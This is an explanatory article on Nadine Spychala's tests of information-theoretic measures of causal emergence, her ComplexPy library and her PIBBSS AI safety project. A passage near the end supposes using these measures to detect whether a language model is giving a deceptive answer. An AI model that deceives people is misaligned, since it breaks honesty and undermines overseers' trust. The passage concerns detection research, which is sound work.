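# Nadine Spychala's work on measuring causal emergence across scales

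## What Spychala set out to measure

Nadine Spychala is a research software engineer at King's College London and a doctoral researcher in computational neuroscience and complex systems at the University of Sussex. For her doctorate, she tests mathematical measures of complexity and emergence on simulated data to inform their later use on real recordings. In 2024 she also held a fellowship on what such measures might offer AI safety.

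Spychala asks an old question about how the large-scale behaviour of a system relates to the behaviour of its parts. The large scale might be independent of the small, reduce to it, or relate to it in some more complicated way. Reductionists hold that a good enough theory of the smallest constituents would explain everything above them. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) gives the deliberately extreme example of a theory of elementary particles that predicts communism. Emergentists reply that some large-scale phenomena only make sense in terms of other large-scale phenomena. For a long time only philosophers argued about this, because nobody had a formalism for bringing data to bear on it. More recently, several groups have proposed ways to measure the relation using time series, which record how the parts of a system change over time. The groups define emergence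 differently, so their measures can disagree. It is hard to know which measure to believe in a brain, so a simulation, where the investigator at least knows the rules, is a good place to start.

### Emergence and complexity

People often confuse these two words, but Spychala distinguishes them. A system is complex when it combines segregation and integration, meaning that its parts act somewhat independently yet form a coherent whole. Her example is the brain, where some regions deal mainly with language and others with movement, while all the neurons work together to guide behaviour. By this standard, a gas of particles that never interact is not complex, and neither is a set of clocks that tick in lockstep.

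A collection shows emergence when it has a property that none of its elements has. One of Spychala's examples is a flock of starlings, which has a moving, changing outline that no single bird has. The other is consciousness, which a sufficient set of neurons may have but a single neuron does not.

A complexity measure describes how a system's parts relate to one another, while an emergence measure has to compare the whole with its parts and find something in the whole that the parts lack. Emergence measures are also newer and far less tested than complexity measures, which have been studied for a couple of decades.

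### Parts, wholes and bits

The micro variables, X1, X2 and so on, are the parts of a system whose states an investigator records over time. A macro feature, V, is any quantity computed from them. In a flocking simulation that Rosas and colleagues use, the micro variables are the positions and headings of ten birds, and V is the flock's centre of mass. In their version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, the micro variables are the cells of a 15-by-15 board, and V lists the kinds of moving pattern present on it.

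V is derived from the micro variables, possibly with some noise added, a dependence philosophers call supervenience. It therefore cannot contain any information about the future that the complete micro state lacks. But V may still add to what each part predicts separately, because some information about the future may be available only from the parts taken jointly. Making this precise takes some information theory.

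Mutual information, I(A;B), is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Here H(A), the entropy, is the average uncertainty about A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows B. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If B is a perfect copy of the coin, I(A;B) is 1 bit. If B is an unrelated coin, I(A;B) is 0, and if B matches A nine times in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. I(A;B) is the same as I(B;A), so any direction has to come from the order in time, with A as the state of a system now and B as its state a moment later. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) caution in *Greater than the parts*, a review of this approach to emergence, that a positive value is evidence for a model in which A and B are coupled, but does not require that one of them is "sending bits" to the other.

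With two predictors, X1 and X2, and one target, Y, mutual information gives the total that the pair carries about Y but leaves open how that total divides between them. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting it into pieces that are never negative:

- Redundancy is information about Y that X1 and X2 each carry on their own.
- Unique information is what one of them carries and the other lacks, so there is one such piece for each predictor.
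- Synergy is information that X1 and X2 carry only when taken together.

Mediano and colleagues illustrate the difference between redundant and synergistic information with a pair of eyes. Either eye alone provides information about colour, so that information is redundant. The extra information about depth requires both eyes, so it is synergistic.

Coin tosses can show redundancy and synergy in exact numbers. If you toss one fair coin and write the result on two slips of paper, X1 and X2, each slip gives 1 bit of information about the toss, which is the target Y. Both slips together still give only 1 bit, because a fair toss has only 1 bit of information, and all of it is redundancy. If you instead toss two fair coins and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match, each coin alone gives 0 bits about Y, because the other coin is equally likely to match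 it or differ. The two coins together give 1 bit, all of it synergy.

| Case | X1 alone | X2 alone | Both together | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundancy |
| X1 copies the toss, X2 is an unrelated coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to X1 |
| Exclusive-or of two fair coins | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergy |

Most systems mix these, and then the accounting gets harder. The pieces obey three equations:

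I(X1;Y) = redundancy + unique to X1

I(X2;Y) = redundancy + unique to X2

I(X1,X2;Y) = redundancy + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergy

Subtracting the first two lines from the third cancels the unique pieces and leaves synergy minus redundancy. This is −1 bit for the two slips and +1 bit for the exclusive-or. Information theorists had used this difference for decades under the name interaction information, and were puzzled that it could be negative. Williams and Beer traced the puzzle to its mixing of synergy and redundancy, which are separate quantities. The mixing can also hide synergy completely. Suppose Y consists of coin A and the exclusive-or of coins B and C, while X1 consists of coins A and B, and X2 of coins A and C. Each predictor alone gives 1 bit about Y and the two together give 2, so the difference is zero, although one bit is synergistic.

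Three equations can't determine four unknown pieces, so Williams and Beer defined one of them, redundancy, separately. For each outcome of Y, they took the smallest amount of information that any predictor gives about that outcome, then averaged these amounts over the outcomes. In one of their examples, Y has three equally likely outcomes, 0, 1 and 2. X1 reveals whether outcome 2 occurred, and X2 reveals whether outcome 1 did. Together the predictors give 1.58 bits about Y, which their definition divides into 0.58 bits of redundancy, 0.33 unique to each predictor and 0.33 of synergy.

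Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, notes that this definition behaves unintuitively on some distributions, and that a common alternative takes redundancy to be the smaller of the two overall mutual informations. On the three-outcome example, the alternative gives 0.92 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.67 bits of synergy. Changing the definition therefore doubles the synergy on the same data. The number of pieces also grows very fast. Jansma counts 4 with two predictors, 18 with three and 166 with four. Anyone applying the full decomposition to a flock, let alone a brain, faces both problems.

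In the case of emergence, the predictors describe the system's present and the target is its future. If the future of two cells depends only on whether their present states differ, neither cell alone predicts anything, but the macro feature V = X1 exclusive-or X2 does. V adds nothing when the states of both cells are already known. Rosas and colleagues use the term causal emergence for cases like this, where a macro feature predicts the system's future in a way that no single part does. Whole-parts emergence, the measure at the centre of Spychala's work, is a practical test for causal emergence.

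### Why "causal" needs care

An investigator can apply these definitions without intervening in the system, by recording the parts, computing V, and working out how well present values predict later ones. This fits a notion of causation that goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the economist Clive Granger, in which A causes B if the past of A helps to predict the future of B. Rosas and colleagues accept this notion for observational data, where they describe causality as "predictive ability".

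Many researchers think prediction is too weak to count as causation. For the computer scientist Judea Pearl, X causes Y if setting X from outside would change Y. Suppose an unrecorded neuron drives two recorded ones, reaching A after 10 milliseconds and B after 20. A's activity will then predict B's very well, but silencing A will not affect B. Jansma says that a measure of causality has to be interventional and cannot be obtained from the joint distribution alone. He is criticizing a decomposition by Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues, not the framework that Spychala tests, but his objection also applies to her measures because they use only the joint distribution of present and future states. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, extend the objection to most work that applies information decomposition to causality. They argue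 that this work still relies on Granger's notion of causality and so cannot automatically exclude hidden common causes.

Mediano and colleagues reply that their framework belongs to neither school. Its formulas take a joint distribution as input and work the same way regardless of its source. The results can be interpreted as interventional if the distribution reflects what happens when someone sets the present state and the system meets a few further conditions. If the distribution comes from passive recording, the results describe prediction. On their account, correlation and causation differ because of hidden variables, so the two kinds of analysis agree when an investigator has measured everything relevant, and any shortfall is due to the measurement rather than the theory.

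This reply is right about the formulas, but accepting it means accepting most of the objection for brain data, since nobody records every relevant variable in a brain. Rosas and colleagues had themselves listed unobserved variables as an open problem. The reply is much stronger for simulations, where Spychala can record every part, so unrecorded variables can't explain the results.

Even in a simulation, though, the agreement is less complete than the reply suggests, because mutual information depends on how often a system visits each state as well as on the rule it follows. If both coins in the exclusive-or example are weighted to land heads nine times in ten, each coin alone gives about 0.21 bits about the result, out of a total of 0.68. The synergy is no longer pure, even though the rule is the same and nothing is hidden. The discrepancy is larger in the copying example, where the future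 state Y copies X1, and X2 always matches X1 but has no effect on Y. Recordings of this system show 1 bit of redundancy, but if X1 and X2 are set independently, the same bit is unique to X1.

Interventionists deal with this by choosing the input distribution. Yang and colleagues give every combination of source states equal weight, which makes the sources independent and, as they prove for two sources, eliminates redundancy. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi did the same in 2013 in a rival theory, also called causal emergence, which compares the causal power of a system's micro and macro descriptions. Rosas and colleagues object that equal weighting can count transitions the system never makes, and that it requires exact knowledge of the micro-level rule, which is unavailable in most applications. The terminology is also disputed for interventional definitions. Dewhurst (2020),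 in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, examined whether Hoel's measure is really causal or emergent.

An intervention also leaves some choices open. Jansma's measure is the largest change in the average output that setting an input can produce. For one input of an exclusive-or, this is |1 − 2p|, where p is the probability that the other input is 1. It is zero for fair coins and 0.8 for the weighted ones, so the result still depends on the rest of the system.

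Some of this dispute is about whether to study what a system does when left alone or what it would do if someone intervened on it. Spychala's measures are computed from observed time series, so they concern what the system does when left alone. "Causal emergence" in her work is therefore safest to read as a claim about prediction. A positive result does not by itself show that changing the macro feature would change what happens next.

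She has released a software library for applying such measures, project reports including Spychala (2022), and a recorded talk on emergence and AI safety. The talk comes from the 2024 symposium of PIBBSS (2024), a research initiative that studies parallels between natural and artificial intelligence.

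## How whole-parts emergence is defined and computed

In their 2020 theory, Rosas and colleagues define causal emergence in terms of unique information. A macro feature V is causally emergent when

Un(V; X′ | X) > 0

X stands for all the micro variables now, and a prime marks the later time, so X′ stands for the same variables later. Un is the unique information, meaning the information V provides about X′ that none of X1, X2 and so on provides alone. Several parts together may also provide it, though stricter versions of the definition exclude information available from pairs of parts or larger groups. Even the basic version excludes a feature that only copies one part, such as the position of a particular bird.

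To use this definition, an investigator has to propose a feature V. Rosas and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't require one: a system has a causally emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future. They proved this by taking the whole state X as the feature. The information X holds about the future beyond what the single parts hold is exactly their synergy, and any other feature depends on X, so it can't hold more. The synergy is therefore an upper bound on how emergent any feature of the system can be. But the whole state is a poor macro feature because it summarises nothing, and the theorem doesn't show how to find a better one.

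The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Two fair coins carry 1 bit of synergy about their exclusive-or. The same coins can also be described by Z1, which records whether they differ, and Z2, which records the first coin. This description loses no information, but Z1 alone now gives the exclusive-or, so the synergy has become unique information. In their 2022 review, Mediano and colleagues defend this dependence as natural for a theory about parts and wholes. That is reasonable for a flock, where the birds are obvious parts, but more awkward for scalp recordings of the brain, where each electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Rosas and colleagues list the effect of such mixing as an open question.

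### Sixteen pieces of information

The decomposition of Williams and Beer treats the system's future as a single target, so it shows where information comes from but not where it goes. Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) splits the future in the same way as the present. Two parts give four kinds of information at each time, and so 16 pieces. The current form of the method dates from 2025, when Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, sorted the pieces into six types:

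| Present ↓ / Future → | Redundant | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to X1 | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to X2 | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage (causal decoupling) |

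The four pieces in the bottom row start from synergy and together make up the system's capacity for emergence. Three of them are downward causation, from whole to parts, in which information that the parts held only jointly later appears in individual parts. The fourth is causal decoupling, from whole to whole, in which such information remains available only jointly. Causal decoupling is a separate kind of emergence in the 2020 theory, but in the 2025 classification it counts as storage, as does information that persists in a single part.

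ΦID's extra detail distinguishes systems that an older measure of integrated information scores the same. In one two-bit system, the second bit copies the first. In another, the first bit becomes the exclusive-or of both. In a third, both bits are random except that their parity (whether they match or differ) persists. In all three, the whole system carries 1 bit more information about its future than the two bits, taken separately, carry about their own. The older measure is this difference, so it gives all three the same score. ΦID assigns the bit to transfer in the copying system, to downward causation in the exclusive-or system and to causal decoupling in the parity system.

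For two parts, ΦID gives 15 equations for 16 unknown pieces, so calculating them requires an added definition of redundancy that covers both times. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches to the ordinary, single-target decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. No redundancy function can have all the properties researchers want, because some of those properties contradict one another.

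The central example is the two-bit copy, in which X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and the target is the pair. Many researchers expect each bit to contribute 1 bit of unique information. Williams and Beer's original function instead gives 1 bit of redundancy, as does minimum mutual information, a common alternative that takes the smaller of the two mutual informations. Both functions compare how much information the sources carry, not whether the information is the same. The equations then require 1 bit of synergy as well. If the target is the future of two bits that never change or interact, the choice of function determines whether the system has any capacity for emergence.

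Mediano and colleagues compare choosing a redundancy function to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, and recommend checking results under more than one. They used minimum mutual information, then repeated their analyses with a function based on changes in surprisal, a measure of how unexpected an outcome is. Across 1,053 data sets, the two versions of a corrected measure of integrated information correlated at 0.95. This is reassuring about that measure, but they compared only two of many functions, and the measure combines several pieces, so the result is weak evidence about causal decoupling. *DIPHINE* (2026), which introduces a neural network for estimating all 16 pieces, proves that causal decoupling, the synergy-to-synergy piece, is the hardest to estimate.

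### A test that avoids the full decomposition

Whole-parts emergence, Ψ, avoids most of this work by using only ordinary mutual information:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σj I(Xj;V′)

The first term is the information V provides about its own future. The second is the sum of the information each part provides about V's future. If the first term is larger, some of the information V provides can't have come from any single part.

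Rosas and colleagues prove the link to synergy in three steps:

Ψ ≤ I(X;V′) − Σj I(Xj;V′) ≤ Syn(X;V′) ≤ Syn(X;X′)

The first step holds because V depends on X and so can't predict V′ better than X does. In the middle expression, the sum subtracts every redundant and unique piece at least once, so what remains can't exceed the synergy. The last step holds because V′ depends on X′, so replacing V′ with the full future X′ can't reduce the synergy. A positive Ψ therefore implies positive synergy, so the system must have some emergent feature. This chain doesn't show that the feature is V, which follows from the counting argument in the previous paragraph.

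The companion measure for downward causation, Δ, replaces V's future with the future of a single part and takes the largest result over all parts:

Δ = maxj [ I(V;Xj′) − Σi I(Xi;Xj′) ]

A positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation. V is causally decoupled if Ψ is positive and a third quantity, Γ, is exactly zero. Γ is the most information V provides about any single part's future.

These quantities suit large systems because each term involves only V and one part, or two parts, and the number of terms in Ψ grows in proportion to the number of parts. Computing them doesn't require choosing a redundancy function, although the result is proved only for functions that meet certain assumptions. Minimum mutual information meets them, but a function that gives the two-bit copy no redundancy does not, because it yields no synergy about the pair's future even though the future parity can be predicted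 only from both bits together.

The result also requires V to depend only on the present micro state, apart from noise. Otherwise, a regular signal unrelated to the system would have a positive Ψ because its present value predicts its future value and no part of the system does.

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary. Zero or a negative value is inconclusive, and the same is true of Δ.

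### Three small systems

Take two fair bits whose parity persists with probability 0.9, and let V be the parity. Knowing V leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about V′, so I(V;V′) is about 0.53 bits. Neither bit alone gives any information about the future parity, so the sum is zero and Ψ is about 0.53. V also gives no information about either bit's future, so Δ and Γ are both zero and this is pure causal decoupling. Rosas and colleagues describe such a feature as "a sort of statistical ghost" that persists without any individual part influencing it.

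In another example, the first bit becomes the exclusive-or of both bits, and the second becomes a fresh coin toss. V is again the exclusive-or. Its future value depends on the fresh toss, which nothing in the present predicts, so both terms of Ψ are zero. But V completely determines the first bit's next state, and neither bit alone gives any information about it, so Δ is 1 bit. Ψ fails to detect emergence here because it only measures how V predicts its own future.

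A system of four bits shows a different failure. The first two bits are copies of a single fair bit that never changes. The other two are random except that their parity never changes. Let V consist of the copied bit and the parity. V reveals 2 bits about its own future. Each of the two copies reveals 1 bit, and the other two bits reveal nothing alone, so

Ψ = 2 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0

The parity is just as emergent as before, and if V were the parity alone, Ψ would be 1. But the sum subtracts the copied bit twice, although V contains it only once, and the extra subtraction cancels the bit of synergy. A third copy would lower Ψ to −1, and each further copy would lower it by another bit. Redundancy is common in flocks and brains, the systems people most want to study, so this is a serious weakness of the measure.

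### The original tests

Rosas and colleagues tried the measure on two simulations and one set of brain recordings. The simulations were standard examples of emergence, so they mainly tested whether the measure matches intuition.

For the Game of Life, Rosas and colleagues placed up to two moving patterns on a collision course, varying their types and positions, and ran the rule for 1,000 steps so that the board could settle. They repeated this 50,000 times, and their pattern detector failed to recognise the result in only 2% of runs. V listed the patterns present, regardless of position or orientation. The mutual information between the initial and final V was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58 ± 0.02, so the individual cells contributed 0.41 in total. Γ was 0.009, about a hundredth of that mutual information. Rosas and colleagues concluded that the patterns may be causally decoupled from the cells. Their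 caution is appropriate because the formal condition requires Γ to be zero.

In the flocking model, each bird steers towards the flock's centre, away from its nearest neighbour and into line with the birds around it. Rosas and colleagues varied the strength of avoidance and ran 25 simulations of 5,000 steps at each setting. Ψ was positive only at intermediate avoidance, where flocks form and break up. With strong avoidance, the birds scattered and the centre of mass predicted its own future poorly. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slow-moving centre that predicted its own future well, but the information individual birds gave about that future added up to more. The researchers attributed the negative Ψ without avoidance to redundancy and warned that it did not rule out emergence.

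Another concern is that the researchers transformed the flock data before computing Ψ. They replaced each bird's position with its distance from the centre of the environment, then took the changes from step to step. If these distances don't include direction, they don't determine the flock's centre of mass. Under the theory, V must depend only on the micro variables in the calculation. V would then fail this condition, and a positive Ψ would be weaker evidence of emergence.

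The recordings came from 64 electrodes on the surface of a macaque's left hemisphere as the animal reached. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the wrist's position in three dimensions from the electrode signals at a single moment, and used its output as V. The wrist's actual position was unsuitable because it also depends on brain activity that the electrodes missed. The researchers trained the decoder on 60% of the data and computed Ψ on the rest. With a gap of 8 milliseconds, or one sample, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for gaps of up to about 0.2 seconds.

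Brain signals change smoothly, so almost any combination of electrodes will predict its own future to some extent. As a control, Rosas and colleagues shuffled the wrist positions in time, retrained the decoder and found a significantly lower Ψ. This comparison is better evidence than the positive value alone, since it suggests that information about movement raises Ψ beyond what smoothness alone would produce. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

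### Correcting the double counting

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct Ψ by adding back the redundancy that it subtracts too often. In a system of n parts, the sum includes information that all n parts share n times, when once would be enough. The first correction therefore adds it back n − 1 times:

Corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information about V′ that all n parts share)

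The next correction accounts for information that groups of n − 1 parts share, adjusting for the overlap between those groups. Later corrections do the same for smaller groups, down to pairs. After the last one, the calculation has subtracted each piece of redundant information exactly once. The result equals the synergy about V′, provided V predicts its own future as well as the full micro state does. Investigators can stop early to save computation. Using the corrections requires choosing a redundancy function, and Sas and colleagues chose minimum mutual information.

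The first correction substantially changed the flock's Ψ values. Sas and colleagues reran the model with the original settings, using 20 simulations for each of three levels of avoidance. With no avoidance, the average Ψ rose from −1.39 to 0.66, although the uncorrected values varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.65. At intermediate avoidance it rose only from 0.63 to 0.78, and at high avoidance it barely moved from 0.34. With all corrections applied, Ψ was highest for the rigid, circling flock and fell steadily as avoidance increased. Double counting was therefore partly responsible for the earlier peak at intermediate avoidance, which had seemed to match the intuition that emergence lies between order and disorder. Sas and colleagues want to test a finer range of settings and other kinds of movement before drawing a firm conclusion.

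They also analysed real schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, filmed from above in a shallow tank. Across six recordings of 10,000 time steps each, the first correction raised the average Ψ from −0.01 to 0.98 and Δ from −1.28 to −1.10. Sas and colleagues take the negative Δ as a sign that there is no downward causation in the schools, but it can't show that, for the same reason that a negative Ψ can't rule out emergence.

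One correction was enough for the flock and the fish because all ten animals carried similar information about the centre of mass. In the four-bit system, the first correction has no effect because only two of the four bits share information about V′. Ψ stays at 0 after the second correction and reaches the correct value of 1 bit only after the third and last.

The choice of minimum mutual information matters as well. Because it compares only amounts of information, the correction can add back "shared" information that the parts do not share. With this function, the fully corrected measure in fact simplifies to

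I(V;V′) − maxj I(Xj;V′)

which is V's information about its own future minus that of the best single part. This is a much easier test to pass than the original, which subtracts the contributions of all the parts. Two independent bits that never change pass it if V is simply the pair, since the pair reveals 2 bits about its future and either bit alone reveals 1.

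## Spychala's library, test systems and AI safety project

Spychala has published the software she wrote to run her tests, but she does not appear to have published a thesis, preprint or poster with results from them. Her King's College London profile describes the test systems as "canonical models of complex dynamical systems", meaning standard simulations that researchers already understand fairly well.

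### ComplexPy

Spychala complains that the code for measures of emergence is spread across many repositories and programming languages, and that some of it needs MATLAB, which is commercial software. When researchers compare two measures, differences in data formats, estimators or default settings could explain why the results disagree. In a profile for the Software Sustainability Institute, which promotes better research software, Spychala says that software obstacles have often hurt her productivity. She wrote a Python library, ComplexPy, so that others could run several measures on the same data without repeating the work of getting them running.

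In March 2022, after a mentoring programme at Open Life Science, which trains researchers in open science, Spychala reported that one measure was working. She had spent about three months getting its MATLAB code to run from Python through a bridge called oct2py. Her mentor and code reviewers urged her to rewrite the code in Python. She planned to do so, add a second measure and release a first version within the next year.

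By 2025 ComplexPy had an open licence, installation guides and an explanation of the theory, but no numbered release. It still depended on MATLAB, and users needed a copy from 2023 or later, plus a connector that matched its version. Spychala listed removing this dependency among her main goals. Until she does, people without a MATLAB licence can read the code but can't run it as intended, which is one of the problems she built the library to fix.

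ComplexPy's main feature is a single function call that applies every chosen measure to every chosen model. The user supplies functions that generate or load the data, and the parameter values to try, such as how strongly the parts of a network influence each other. The user also supplies functions that compute the measures, and their settings, such as the choice of redundancy function. A fifth input collects all the parameters. ComplexPy runs every combination and returns a table listing each result with the settings that produced it. With ten coupling strengths, ten noise levels and two redundancy functions, one call would return 200 results. This makes it easy to see whether a finding depends on one setting, provided the user reports the whole table and not just the most striking rows.

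ComplexPy has two versions of whole-parts emergence, one computed from ordinary mutual information and the other from information decomposition. Spychala describes them as the same measure, but they can give different values.

Take a network of two nodes. Each node's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus Gaussian noise, and V is the sum of the two nodes. V gives 0.737 bits about its own future, however strongly the noise in one node correlates with the noise in the other. The information from each node does depend on that correlation, and exact formulas give these values in bits:

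| Noise correlation | Each node about V's future | Ψ from ordinary mutual information | Synergy, using minimum mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.459 | −0.181 | 0.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.611 | −0.485 | 0.126 |
| 0.9 | 0.714 | −0.690 | 0.023 |

If the decomposition version gives the synergy, the two versions differ even in sign. They differ by the redundancy, which Ψ subtracts. A decomposition version that also subtracted the redundancy would match Ψ here under any redundancy function, because the equations for two parts fix the difference between synergy and redundancy.

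Even then, the match depends on V. In the earlier exclusive-or example with a fresh coin toss, Ψ is 0 although the bits carry 1 bit of synergy about their joint future. Anyone running both versions should therefore check which pieces of information the decomposition version adds up and which future they are about.

### Test systems

ComplexPy can run any simulation that a user writes as a function. In 2025 Spychala still planned to add support for eight-node networks, Kuramoto oscillators and recorded data. She also planned to add complexity measures and two other emergence measures, dynamical independence and G-emergence.

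Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a full decomposition becomes intractable at six or more variables, so eight nodes are harder to handle with the decomposition version than with the ordinary one. For larger systems, researchers have to decompose pairs or other small groups and combine the results, which can miss synergy that only appears in larger groups.

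Kuramoto oscillators are a standard model of synchronisation. Each oscillator has a phase θ, like the position of a clock hand, and a natural speed ω. The others pull its phase towards theirs with strength K:

rate of change of θi = ωi + (K/n) Σj sin(θj − θi)

The n oscillators drift separately when coupling is weak and lock together when it is strong, so changing one number moves the system between disorder and order. The degree of synchrony is an obvious choice of macro feature, but it exposes a problem with Ψ. If the oscillators start at random phases, a single phase gives no information about synchrony, which depends only on the differences between phases. The term that Ψ subtracts is then zero, so Ψ equals the information synchrony gives about its own future. Whole-parts emergence can therefore be positive even when K is zero and the oscillators never interact, because their phases still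 drift apart predictably. This is consistent with the theory, which defines emergence by prediction, but many people would call it a false positive.

A simulation makes a check like this possible because the investigator sets the coupling. An earlier comparison by researchers at Imperial College London and Sussex shows how much a simulation can reveal. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, tested five measures of integrated information, which in different ways compare a whole system with the same system cut into parts. They also tested causal density, the average flow of information between parts. Their networks followed a simple rule:

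next state = A × present state + noise

The matrix A holds the strength of every connection. Because the noise was Gaussian, the researchers could compute the measures from A and the noise correlations without generating any data, so sampling error couldn't explain the differences they found.

They began with the two-node network from the table above. As the noise correlation approaches 1, the nodes become copies of each other, and a good measure of integration should fall to zero. Three of the six measures did. They then compared six networks of eight nodes, scaled to the same overall coupling strength and with uncorrelated noise. These were a fully connected network, a one-way ring, a two-way ring, a "small-world" ring with two long-range connections, and two networks that earlier work had optimised for high integrated information.

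| Measure | Two nodes, noise correlation near 1 | Highest-scoring eight-node network | Overall behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Becomes negative | One-way ring | Erratic |
| Stochastic interaction | Grows without limit | Optimised, weighted | Mostly follows noise correlation |
| Integrated synergy | Falls to zero | One-way ring | Reflects segregation and integration |
| Decoder-based | Falls to zero | One-way ring | Reflects segregation and integration |
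| Geometric | Does not change | One-way ring | Mostly follows coupling |
| Causal density | Falls to zero | Optimised, weighted | Reflects segregation and integration |

No two measures agreed across all the tests. Integrated synergy and the geometric measure ranked the eight-node networks identically but behaved differently on two-node systems, so agreement on one set of systems is weak evidence of agreement elsewhere. Mutual information between the networks' past and present states also gave the same ranking, so neither measure added anything to it on this test. Networks with more small-world structure tended to score lower on both measures.

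The whole-minus-sum measure performed poorly, and whole-parts emergence may have similar problems because it double counts shared information in the same way. Mediano and colleagues thought the erratic behaviour of whole-minus-sum made it less promising for use on real data.

They also found an error in the published formula for the decoder-based measure. The simulations published with it were correct, so anyone who had programmed the measure from the formula would have got different results from the published ones. This supports Spychala's case for a shared library that many people can check.

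However, simulations are a limited test, because knowing a system's rule does not reveal how emergent or integrated it is. The expected result is clear at extremes, such as perfectly correlated noise, but there is no independent standard for whether a one-way ring should score higher than a small-world network. Mediano and colleagues also used only linear systems with Gaussian noise, split into equal halves. Kuramoto oscillators would extend this kind of test to a nonlinear system.

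### The AI safety project

In the summer of 2024 PIBBSS ran a fellowship in London that paired researchers from fields such as complex systems with mentors in AI safety. Spychala was a part-time fellow, and her project was called "Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence for AI safety". She presented it online at a PIBBSS symposium on 12 September 2024, in a 30-minute slot that included questions. PIBBSS links to a recording of her talk but not to a paper or post on the project, though it links to papers or posts by several other fellows.

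In AI, people often use "emergence" in a different sense, for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. Riedl and Rosas point out that such jumps can be artefacts of how researchers score the models. The measures Spychala works with do not depend on these jumps, and investigators can compute them for a model of any size. Investigators must choose the parts, the macro feature and the time step themselves because, as Riedl and Rosas stress, the theory does not specify them.

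The parts of a language model could be individual neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which draw information from earlier in the text. The choice can change the result, just as describing two coins differently turned synergy into unique information. An attention head also produces a long list of numbers at each step, and investigators usually reduce that list to one number, which discards most of what the head computes.

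For a safety evaluation, the macro feature V might be whether the model is giving a deceptive answer. But if an investigator records one number per head and judges deception from the text, V probably depends on more than the recorded parts, and a positive Ψ may only mean that the recording left something out. An investigator could instead learn V from the recorded parts. McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues do this in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*, since the relevant macro features are often hard to identify in advance. Riedl and Rosas describe it as using Ψ as a training objective. However, a learned feature may score highly without meaning anything to a safety evaluator.

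A time step could go from one generated token (a word or piece of a word) to the next, or from one layer to the next within a single token. When the steps are tokens, the model also reuses stored results from all the earlier text, so the activations at one step are only part of the state that determines the next.

Two studies from 2026 made these choices for ΦID. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads as parts and each generated token as a time step. In one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead used "experts", blocks that the model switches on selectively. They recorded the overall size of each part's output while models wrote 100-token answers to prompts in six categories, from grammar to emotional understanding. They applied ΦID to every pair of parts and ranked the parts by how far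 persistent synergy outweighed persistent redundancy in their pairs. This measures a capacity for emergence but does not identify a particular emergent feature.

Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones across the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In Pythia-1B, which has saved copies from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and formed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of attention heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced it least.

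They also trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model, with five runs for each choice of half. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half beat training a random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and training the redundant half by about 5. With supervised training on worked examples, which half they trained made no significant difference.

These interventions are better evidence than the correlations alone, but they don't separate the effects of synergy from those of depth. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers, which may matter more for mathematics for reasons other than synergy. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within the same layers would help settle this. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a head's output is a crude summary of its activity, and that they left out the multilayer perceptrons, which hold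 many of a model's parameters.

Accounts also differ on which redundancy function the study used. The study's methods give Williams and Beer's original definition, but Riedl and Rosas say it used minimum mutual information. Rosas co-wrote both papers. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to know which function the code used.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that treats either heads or layers as parts and uses a delay of one step and minimum mutual information. It excludes pairs with fewer than five valid time steps. That threshold is very low, because five steps give only four transitions for estimating how four variables change together.

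Using Ψ on a whole model would raise a different statistical problem, because estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high and Ψ subtracts one estimate for every part. For Gaussian variables, the excess is roughly 0.7/N bits per estimate, where N is the number of independent time steps. With 200 heads and 100 steps, this would lower Ψ by about 1.4 bits, enough to hide a modest positive result. Researchers can correct for the excess by shuffling the data in time repeatedly, calculating the average Ψ of the shuffled versions, and subtracting it from the original Ψ, but the corrected value would still double-count real redundancy.

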